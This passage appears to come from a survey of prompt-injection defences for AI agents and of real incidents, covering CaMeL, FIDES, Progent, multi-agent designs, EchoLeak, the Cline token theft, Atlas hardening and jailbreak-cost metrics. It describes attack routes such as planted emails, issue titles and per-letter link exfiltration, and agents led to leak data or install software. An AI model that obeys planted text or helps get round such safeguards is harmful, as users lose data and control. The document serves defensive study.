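Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but cannot add a branch. If the plan is to accept a meeting when the calendar is free and decline it otherwise, someone who can add events to the calendar can make the agent decline the meeting but can't make it send a payment.

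This holds however persuasive the attacker is, so it is a stronger result than a low attack success rate. It still covers less than a user might expect, because the stranger can corrupt the summary that the reader writes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) mentions an email that makes the summary empty. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's design goals explicitly exclude preventing harms of this kind.

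The policy may also permit a harmful action. *PlanGuard* (2026), which describes another defence with an isolated planner, gives the example of a user who says "Pay the bill in the email". The planner can confirm that the user wants to make a payment, but the amount and account number come only from the email.

Private data can also leak through the agent's behaviour. If a program visits a website only when the inbox contains a letter from a hospital, the website's owner learns about the letter from the visit. Security researchers call this a side channel. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two working side channels against its own system.

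The protection makes agents somewhat less useful. Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's reported results on AgentDojo, where it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

### Tracking trust without hiding everything

CaMeL's planner has to write a program for data it has never seen, which makes some tasks awkward. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides less data from its planner. The planner works one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, and sees trusted data directly. The system's software replaces a value with a variable name only if showing the value would change the security label of the whole conversation.

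FIDES gives each value an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people who may read it. If the agent combines two values x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

$$\mathrm{readers}(x, y) = \mathrm{readers}(x) \cap \mathrm{readers}(y)$$

If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one email, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, the agent may send a summary of both only to Ben and Cal. Data combined from several sources is also labeled untrusted if any of the sources is untrusted. A developer can use that label to stop a payment whenever untrusted text could have influenced the decision to make it.

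The next table shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across the four environments, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks without policy checks and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50%, so it recovered only a small part of the loss. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised FIDES's score in the travel environment from 41% to 68%.

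The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening hidden values and acting on them. The test favoured FIDES in two ways. The attacks were static, and the researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted only if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A developer wouldn't know in advance where real attacks would appear, and would either miss some attacks or label more data as untrusted, which would leave the agent able to complete fewer tasks.

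### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and checks every tool call against a list of rules. If the agent is asked to summarize recent mail, the rules might allow it to read the latest 20 messages and do nothing else. Software blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any untrusted text. It then updates them as the agent learns more. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a new rule can limit Slack messages to that name. Before an update takes effect, another program checks whether

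$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

where A(P) is the set of tool calls the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set the new rules would allow. If the update only removes permissions, it takes effect automatically. If it would allow anything new, somebody has to approve it. A planted email that tricks the model into adding a rule for sending mail would therefore produce a request for approval.

With GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents still completed about as many tasks. However, the software in these tests approved every new permission automatically to simulate a careless user, so the low rates show that the model wrote good rules but don't test the approval step. The initial rules alone had already reduced AgentDojo's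 rate to 2.5%, and it fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop attacks on the text an agent writes. People who write rules by hand also make mistakes.

### Designs for narrower jobs

Progent and FIDES are meant to protect agents that do many kinds of work. If an agent has one job, a simpler design may be enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, including the dual-model pattern and CaMeL's use of a program.

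| Pattern | How it works | What remains possible or gets lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can't use what an action finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | An attacker can change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | An attacker can get their own document misclassified |
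| Dual model | A planner uses the reader's answers without seeing them | An attacker can corrupt those answers |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that ordinary software runs | An attacker can alter data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | A malicious user can still influence the first action |

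The map-reduce pattern suits screening job applications. A language model scores each CV separately, so text planted in one applicant's CV can't lower a rival's score. The planted text can still raise that applicant's score, and the designer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Most tests of these defences use static attacks. Ma and colleagues built an adaptive attacker, but it had no information about which defence it faced. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack written specifically for it.

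The attack targeted the model that updates Progent's rules. It described the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised, to try to get the model to add a rule allowing it. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to act as the agent and to write the rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, paired each task with every attacker goal for its environment, and ran the whole test three times.

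| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under the standard attack with Progent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

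Progent worked in this test, which did not show any of its assumptions to be false. The best evidence comes from the banking tasks, where Progent stopped about nine attacks in ten and the agent completed as many tasks as before. On Slack, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the agent was doing less. The office results provide no evidence about security, because no attack succeeded there even without a defence.

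The adaptive attack was also weak. On Slack it did worse than the standard attack, and Narisetty and colleagues think its softer wording made the agent less likely to obey. They did not try the obvious way around Progent, which is an attack that reaches its goal using only tools the rules already allow. They also did not use an automated search, as Nasr and colleagues had. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this kind of design, though they are open about these limits. Progent also made the agent use about 15 times as many model calls for each task.

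### Systems with several agents

Some developers divide a job among several agents, with one coordinating the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that running CaMeL inside each agent does not protect the whole system.

In their experiment, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent retrieved the records, one of which contained a planted request to send a copy to an outside address. The coordinator's reader summarised the records, and the coordinator's program put the summary inside its instruction to a notification agent. That agent's planner therefore read the planted request as if its user had written it. Although every agent followed CaMeL's rules, the notification agent added an email to its plan and sent the applicants' details to the attacker.

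Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner can refer to the data only by name. They compared the designs on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the new design.

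Without CaMeL, nearly all the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test can't show how much CaMeL would help it against stronger attacks. Using CaMeL in each agent also lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. The new version lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and about one point for the strongest two.

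In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tried a different set of defences on a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. They gave each agent only the tools for its role, cryptographically signed messages between agents, checked messages for planted instructions and monitored for unusual communication patterns. Together, these measures reduced the share of successful attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%.

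That figure comes from a narrow test of one system with three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), using 50 fixed prompts for each of 14 types of attack. Paul and Nandy report how much delay the defences added, but not how many legitimate tasks the system still completed. Their results by category also don't match the overall 4.2%. Weighting the four categories by their number of attack types gives the reported 31.2% without the defences, but 3.2% with them.

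Signatures cut successful attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy attribute the drop to attackers being unable to forge signatures. That explanation is also incomplete, because an agent already misled by a planted document will send its next message with a genuine signature. The receiving agent would also need a record that the message was based on an untrusted document, which CaMeL's tags preserve.

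### Who decides what the agent may do?

All these defences need someone to decide which actions to allow and which data to trust. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments with no data policies, partly because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. A company faces the same choice for every tool its agents use. If it lets a model write the rules, an attacker may be able to influence the model. If employees write them, they have to anticipate every legitimate task.

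Labels can be wrong from the start. Most systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, so an attacker can get around them by persuading the user to paste in text. Narisetty and colleagues also note that FIDES, as deployed, treats unlabeled data as trusted. If a developer forgets to label one tool's output, no policy will catch an attack that arrives through it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

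Some tasks can't be planned without reading untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in Alice's email, the agent has to read the email to find out what to do. This is a practical form of the contextual integrity objection that legitimate messages also change what an agent should do. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks as depending on data in this way, including 16 of the 37 banking and Slack tasks.

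FIDES partly addresses this problem by letting its planner ask the isolated reader a question with a restricted answer, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The planner sees only "yes" or "no", which leaves no room for a planted instruction. It can then create the calendar event using details that the reader extracts and the planner never sees. An attacker can still add a false meeting to the calendar, but can't turn the request into a payment. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so the completion rates above don't measure how well it works. Restricted answers also don't help much with a to-do list that could contain anything.

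### Users who approve everything

Most of these systems ask the user when software can't decide whether to allow an action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and a recent experiment suggests that such approvals are common. Willison describes a study published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. People may take less care in a study than with their own files, but a refusal rate this low makes user approval a poor final safeguard.

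Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which Claude Code itself decides whether to stop an action. It would have blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic made it the default on most of its plans that month. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so a true success rate of about 4% is still plausible if repeated attempts on a scenario tend to give the same result. Willison wants more independent evidence. He doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package that a project's instructions present as a normal part of running its tests.

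Asking users for approval less often may make each request more effective. In the AgentDojo tests of Progent, only 6% of rule updates would have needed approval. But users still have to judge those requests, and an attacker will try to make a malicious request look routine.

### What products have adopted

The software-enforced restrictions that Willison describes in widely used products are much narrower than CaMeL or FIDES. In June 2026, OpenAI began releasing Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. This removes one part of Willison's dangerous combination. OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was for people at higher risk and "not meant for everyone", because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

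Anthropic restricts which web addresses Claude can open based on where they came from. Claude's tool for reading web pages was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, so that planted text couldn't make it visit an address containing the user's data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had used this exception to leak a user's name. Paul's site offered a separate link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the name through the links it followed. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

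Both restrictions control how data leaves the system, but neither keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. To do that with CaMeL, developers have to rebuild the agent and describe the format of every tool's output in advance. Progent is easier to add because it can run between an existing agent and its tools, but the test on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that it can still prevent the agent from completing many tasks. Users who connect tools from several companies have a further problem, because developers have to build these defences in. Willison advises those users to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication.

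## What has happened in deployed systems?

People plant instructions for AI systems on the public web, but most of the ones researchers have found are crude, and many come from site owners who just want to keep AI programs away. There is much less evidence of successful attacks on real users.

### Planted text on the public web

In April 2026, Google published a study of prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers first searched for familiar phrases, such as those telling an AI system to disregard its instructions. Most matches came from articles and papers about prompt injection, so the search alone could not give a useful count. Gemini then judged whether each passage fit the page's subject, and people reviewed the results.

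Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text that makes an assistant change its tone. Some site owners asked AI systems to add useful context to summaries or to recommend the owners' businesses over others. Others tried to deter agents, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer. Google thought these few were unlikely to work and saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

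Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is weak evidence of a trend. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each month's archive. A single site owner could also inflate the figure by adding the same text to thousands of pages.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, which is about eight pages in every million. At that rate, an agent that opened 100 random pages a day would open one of these pages about once every three and a half years.

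Attackers can make agents more likely to open their pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, in which the attackers first pushed their sites up the search results. One was a payment scam that posed as software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

Khodayari and colleagues added injections from two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. The next table lists the aims of these injections, some of which had more than one.

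| Aim of the planted text | Injections |
| --- | --- |
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI program | 3,096 |
| Override the instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections. Small open-weight models followed the planted text in 4.2% of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6%. Models followed the text in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, but in 1.1% when they received its HTML, which often shows that the text was hidden from human readers. A developer who strips out the HTML to save space may therefore make an attack more likely to work.

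These results suggest that typical web injections rarely disrupt a summary. They don't show how often an injection would make an agent send an email or make a payment, because the models in this test had no tools.

Both studies also miss text behind a login, wording that isn't on the list of phrases, and pages that show the planted text only to AI agents. A careful attacker would probably use at least one of these, so the counts likely understate how skilled attackers are.

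### CVs and security companies' counts

Hidden text seems to be much more common where people have an obvious reason to use it. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines about 200,000 real CVs collected by the recruiting software company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden injections, and the share had grown noticeably over the previous one to two years.

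More than 90% of these injections contained no explicit instruction, so a phrase search like Google's would have missed them. But it is debatable whether hidden text without an instruction is a prompt injection. If only explicit instructions count, the share falls below 0.1%. Neither figure measures whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job.

Security companies have also published counts, though they have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. Forcepoint reported live injections in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Palo Alto Networks found that 14.2% of the injections its monitoring detected were meant to destroy data. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, only about 1% contained destructive commands. Palo Alto Networks does not say how many pages its percentages are based on, so it's hard to tell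 whether it saw more dangerous websites or classified them differently.

One web page contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another, which advertised fake "military glasses", contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Palo Alto Networks called this the first real attack of its kind that it had observed, but the company knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed ad-checking system.

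### EchoLeak

The best-known vulnerability of this kind is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make it put private data into the web address of an image. The employee's software would then load the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker without a click.

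*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past several defences in turn. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions did not detect the email. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it failed to recognise one way of writing them. Microsoft also limited which sites could supply images, but the permitted sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would pass the request on. Reddy and Gujral recommend limiting outside connections more strictly and setting access rules that take account of where data came from.

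Willison (2025) noted in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that about a dozen products had already had flaws similar to EchoLeak. They shared the dangerous combination he calls the lethal trifecta.

Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Users didn't have to install anything. Providers have fixed some chatbot weaknesses much faster, within a few days.

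Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, and there are no known victims. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft is in the best position to know, but outsiders can't check its records, and a theft that looks like an ordinary image request would be easy to overlook.

### An attack that reached users

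Cline is an AI coding assistant that developers install from npm, a public library of software packages. In December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent running on Claude to sort problem reports, which anyone could post on the project's GitHub page. Their setup inserted each report's title directly into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed what happened next. A researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026 and got no reply, even after several reminders. On 28 January, somebody who had apparently found Khan's public test page copied his method. An instruction planted in the title of a report made the agent install the attacker's code, which led to the theft of the token (a kind of password) that Cline used to publish new versions.

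Khan described the weakness publicly on 9 February, and the maintainers fixed it about half an hour later. The fix closed the original route but didn't cancel the token that the attacker had already stolen. On 17 February, somebody used the token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking the user. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), puts the exposure at about eight hours. Cline then revoked the token and changed how it publishes new versions, according to GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026).

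The package was downloaded about 4,000 times during that time. The number of developer machines affected may be lower than the headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) suggests, because one machine can download a package several times and some downloads may come from automated systems.

Cline stresses that the package contained no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration. Unlike EchoLeak, however, the attack put unwanted software on the computers of people who had not agreed to take part. A criminal could have used the same token to publish something harmful.

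### How OpenAI hardened its browser agent

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that within days, people posted demonstrations of attacks on the browser's agent, including one that hid "copy to clipboard" actions in buttons. The demonstrations showed that Atlas was vulnerable, but not that anyone had used the attacks to steal anything.

By December, OpenAI had trained a language model to look for attacks on Atlas. The model proposes a text to plant, and a simulator runs the Atlas agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The model can use this feedback to revise the text several times before submitting a final version. In one attack it found, a planted email caused the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply instead.

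OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent, concentrating on the attacks that had worked, and released it to all Atlas users. The attacks also exposed weaknesses in other safeguards, including the monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. OpenAI says it can copy the methods of real attackers into the same process. It published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped.

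In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI may find it convenient to lower expectations, but the admission is also awkward because it sells a browser agent. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly wrote that developers can't solve the problem and move on. Neither statement rules out a large reduction in risk.

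In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) quoted Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido, who said that red teaming catches obvious failures without changing the underlying problem. He wanted clearer limits on what AI browser agents may do and whose instructions they follow.

OpenAI moved some way towards this view in March 2026. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective real attacks now resemble the tricks people use on each other, and that filters on incoming text usually miss them. One example, reported by outside researchers in 2025, is an email that looked like a follow-up about a company reorganisation. It claimed that the user's assistant had permission to send an employee's details to a compliance system. OpenAI compares recognising such an attack to detecting a lie, often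 without the necessary context.

The email worked in 50% of OpenAI's tests, but those tests used a request for ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source about the new employee process. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often such attacks succeed, although the case illustrates the problem well. OpenAI also gives no test results for the filters, though its explanation fits the experiment with paired emails, in which two filters did little or no better than guessing.

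OpenAI tries to limit what an attack can do after it has fooled the model. A safeguard called Safe Url checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party information it obtained during the conversation. If so, it either asks the user to approve the exact information or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows about fail earlier because the model refuses, though this leaves out any attacks it hasn't noticed.

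### Comparing developers' own figures

Developers' published attack success rates can't be used to rank their products because they come from different tests. OpenAI reported that 0.05% of its automated attacker's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind's attacker succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's auto mode in which none of 720 attempts succeeded.

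Google's figure is by far the highest partly because it counts successful scenarios rather than successful attempts, and each scenario allowed up to 320 attempts. If the attacker stopped at its first success in a scenario and otherwise used all its attempts, between 0.11% and 0.16% of its attempts succeeded. That is two or three times OpenAI's figure, rather than several hundred times.

The companies also used different attackers and goals, and Google had switched off Gemini's outer defences. A fair comparison would test every product with the same attacker, scenarios and number of attempts, and with its usual safeguards on.

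### Why have there been so few large losses?

None of these incidents caused a large reported loss. This could be because few capable attackers are trying, because few agents have enough access to do serious damage, because the defences work, or because nobody notices the successful attacks. A simple formula for the number of reported incidents shows why it's hard to tell:

$$R = N \cdot a \cdot s \cdot d$$

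N is the number of sessions in which an agent reads outside text and could do serious harm, a is the share of those sessions that contain a capable attack, s is the share of those attacks that succeed, and d is the share of successful attacks that somebody detects and reports.

Suppose there are ten million such sessions and one in 100,000 contains an attack. If 10% of the attacks succeed and people report 10% of those, there will be ten successful attacks and one report. If attacks were ten times as common but people reported only 1% of the successful ones, there would be 100 successful attacks and still one report.

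Some evidence supports each explanation. The web studies found few skilled attempts at theft, which suggests that skilled attackers are scarce, although they are also the hardest to detect. Google says that AI systems have often been unable to carry out harmful actions reliably even after an attack fooled them, so losses may be low partly because agents could do little. If so, losses could rise as agents become more capable. OpenAI's account supports the view that defences work, but it can't include attacks the company failed to detect.

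The Cline case shows how a prompt injection incident could be missing from the statistics. Cline's public advisory described a stolen publishing token. Bargury connected the theft to prompt injection by recovering a deleted problem report from a public archive. Other companies may have recorded similar incidents as ordinary password thefts, and a user who receives a false summary may never find out that it was false.

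Researchers could test these explanations by setting up decoy agents and planting fake passwords that raise an alarm when somebody uses them.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Few capable attackers | Unprotected decoy agents doing realistic work rarely meet a well-made attack |
| Limited access | Losses rise as more agents gain the power to pay or send data, even if attacks per session stay the same |
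| Effective defences | Well-made attacks often reach protected agents and fail, but succeed against unprotected decoys |
| Poor detection | Fake passwords turn up in use, or a search of old records finds thefts that nobody had reported |

Decoys would attract only some kinds of attacker, since a criminal who targets one company's email may never come across them. Providers could learn more from their own records, for example by searching them for an attack method soon after researchers discover it. OpenAI already looks for attacks across its products, so it could publish how many it finds and how many succeed.

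## What would count as progress?

Researchers can learn little from reported losses about whether defences are improving, so they have to measure security in other ways. Attack success rates may fall only because the attacks are out of date. The effort needed to find an attack that still works is often a more informative measure.

### What an attack costs

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares tests for biological misuse on two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The experts broke the first system in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new attack.

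This is a large improvement, but it comes from only two systems in one of the best-defended domains. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about AISI's work, called hours a "pretty rough metric". He said one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. Even for the latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours depending on the company. The choice of systems can therefore make progress look much faster or slower than it is.

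AISI's more recent results concern cyberattacks. The Decoder reported that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. These results can't extend the earlier comparison, because the domain is different and AISI had unusual access to GPT-5.6. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see immediately what the filters had flagged.

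FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimates the cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red teamer. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the test requests in one of five domains, which covered cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon. The dollar figures below are for random search, and the $14,000 minimum comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

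| System | Domain | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnamed earlier system | Biological | 10 minutes | AISI |
| Unnamed later system | Biological | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours | OpenAI |
| Grok 4.5 | Any of five | $58 | Timm and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any of five | $278 | Timm and colleagues |
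| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Any of five | None found, estimated minimum $14,000 | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |

GPT-5.6 looks very secure in the last row and much less secure in the fourth. FAR.AI used only static attacks, whereas AISI's experts could revise their attacks and had inside information. A cost estimate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the system.

The $58 for Grok 4.5 also applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and picks combinations at random. Of the random combinations, 6.3% were universal, compared with 77% of the 500 that the red teamer chose. Someone as experienced as the red teamer would usually need only one or two tries. The $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 is a statistical lower bound on cost, calculated from a search that found no jailbreak, so a longer unsuccessful search would raise it without any change to the model.

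FAR.AI's automated judge missed about 24% of the jailbreaks that people identified. If it missed the same share for every combination, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

### Why a higher cost helps

Making systems harder to break helps even if every system can still be broken, because most attackers have limited time and skill. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and 900 of them would give up after an hour. Raising the time needed from ten minutes to seven hours would stop those 900, but not a government agency that can spend months on the problem. AISI also expects that a novice would need far longer than its own experts did.

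Another reason, according to AISI, is that strong safeguards give defenders time to repair vulnerable software or prepare for new biological threats. That time is limited because developing a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so people will eventually be able to get that ability without any safeguards.

This benefit is smaller if an attacker can simply use another company's model. For someone who would be satisfied with any of several models, the cost is

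$$C = \min(C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_k)$$

where each C is the cost of breaking one of them. Making Claude ten times harder to break leaves the minimum unchanged if Grok is still the cheapest. It does help against attackers who need something that only Claude can do.

Automation can also reverse the gain. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated method that found universal jailbreaks for filters from Anthropic and OpenAI for about $330 and $210, although it took months to develop, needed hundreds of thousands of queries, and ran on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. The cost to each attacker depends on how many people share such a method:

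$$\text{cost per attacker} = \frac{D}{n} + q$$

The average cost per attacker is D/n + q, where D is the cost of developing the method, n is the number of people who use it, and q is what each of them pays to run it. If development costs $200,000 and each run costs $300, a lone attacker pays $200,300. If 1,000 people share the method, the average falls to $500. Expert hours roughly measure the development cost, so they can stay high while the cost to the next attacker falls sharply.

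Developers often publish the percentage of attacks a model refuses rather than the effort a successful attack takes. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who picked attacks from that set at random would need about 12 tries to get past Astra's refusals, up from two or three for Sol. That is about five times as many, but 12 tries still take very little time. The filters around the model would add to the effort, but the percentages don't show by how much.

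### Usefulness at the same level of security

A developer can make attacks more difficult by refusing more requests, so a fair comparison of defenses keeps security fixed and measures how useful the system remains. To compare two filters, the developer could adjust their thresholds until both let through the same share of attacks, then compare how many harmless messages each blocks. This is harder with training, which has no single setting to adjust.

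OpenAI's biology tests show that the two can change independently. The table covers only the model's answers, without the filters around it. "Dual-use" requests have both legitimate and harmful uses.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
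| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests. GPT-5.5 cut those refusals from 30% to 8% and handled severe requests almost as safely. This comes closest to progress at a fixed level of security, though GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on dual-use requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused hardly any harmless requests, but OpenAI acknowledged that it was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5.

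A system improves without a trade-off if it gets better on one measure and no worse on the others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims this kind of improvement for GPT-6 Astra in handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. The claim depends on which requests OpenAI tested. Rando and colleagues pointed out in the 2025 version of their paper that people use language models for so many things that no fixed list of tests can show a defence left everything else intact.

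### What an attacker can do after succeeding

A jailbreak that produces one forbidden sentence does less damage than one that lets someone complete a cyberattack. OpenAI measured this by counting how many CyberGym tasks an attacker could complete with the best universal jailbreak from its automated search, which had used over 700,000 hours of processor time. CyberGym's cybersecurity tasks can take hundreds of tool calls.

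With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker completed 10% at first and none after OpenAI strengthened them. Measuring completed tasks is more informative than counting forbidden replies, but the final 0% result applies to one jailbreak. AISI's universal jailbreaks also appeared to preserve the model's abilities.

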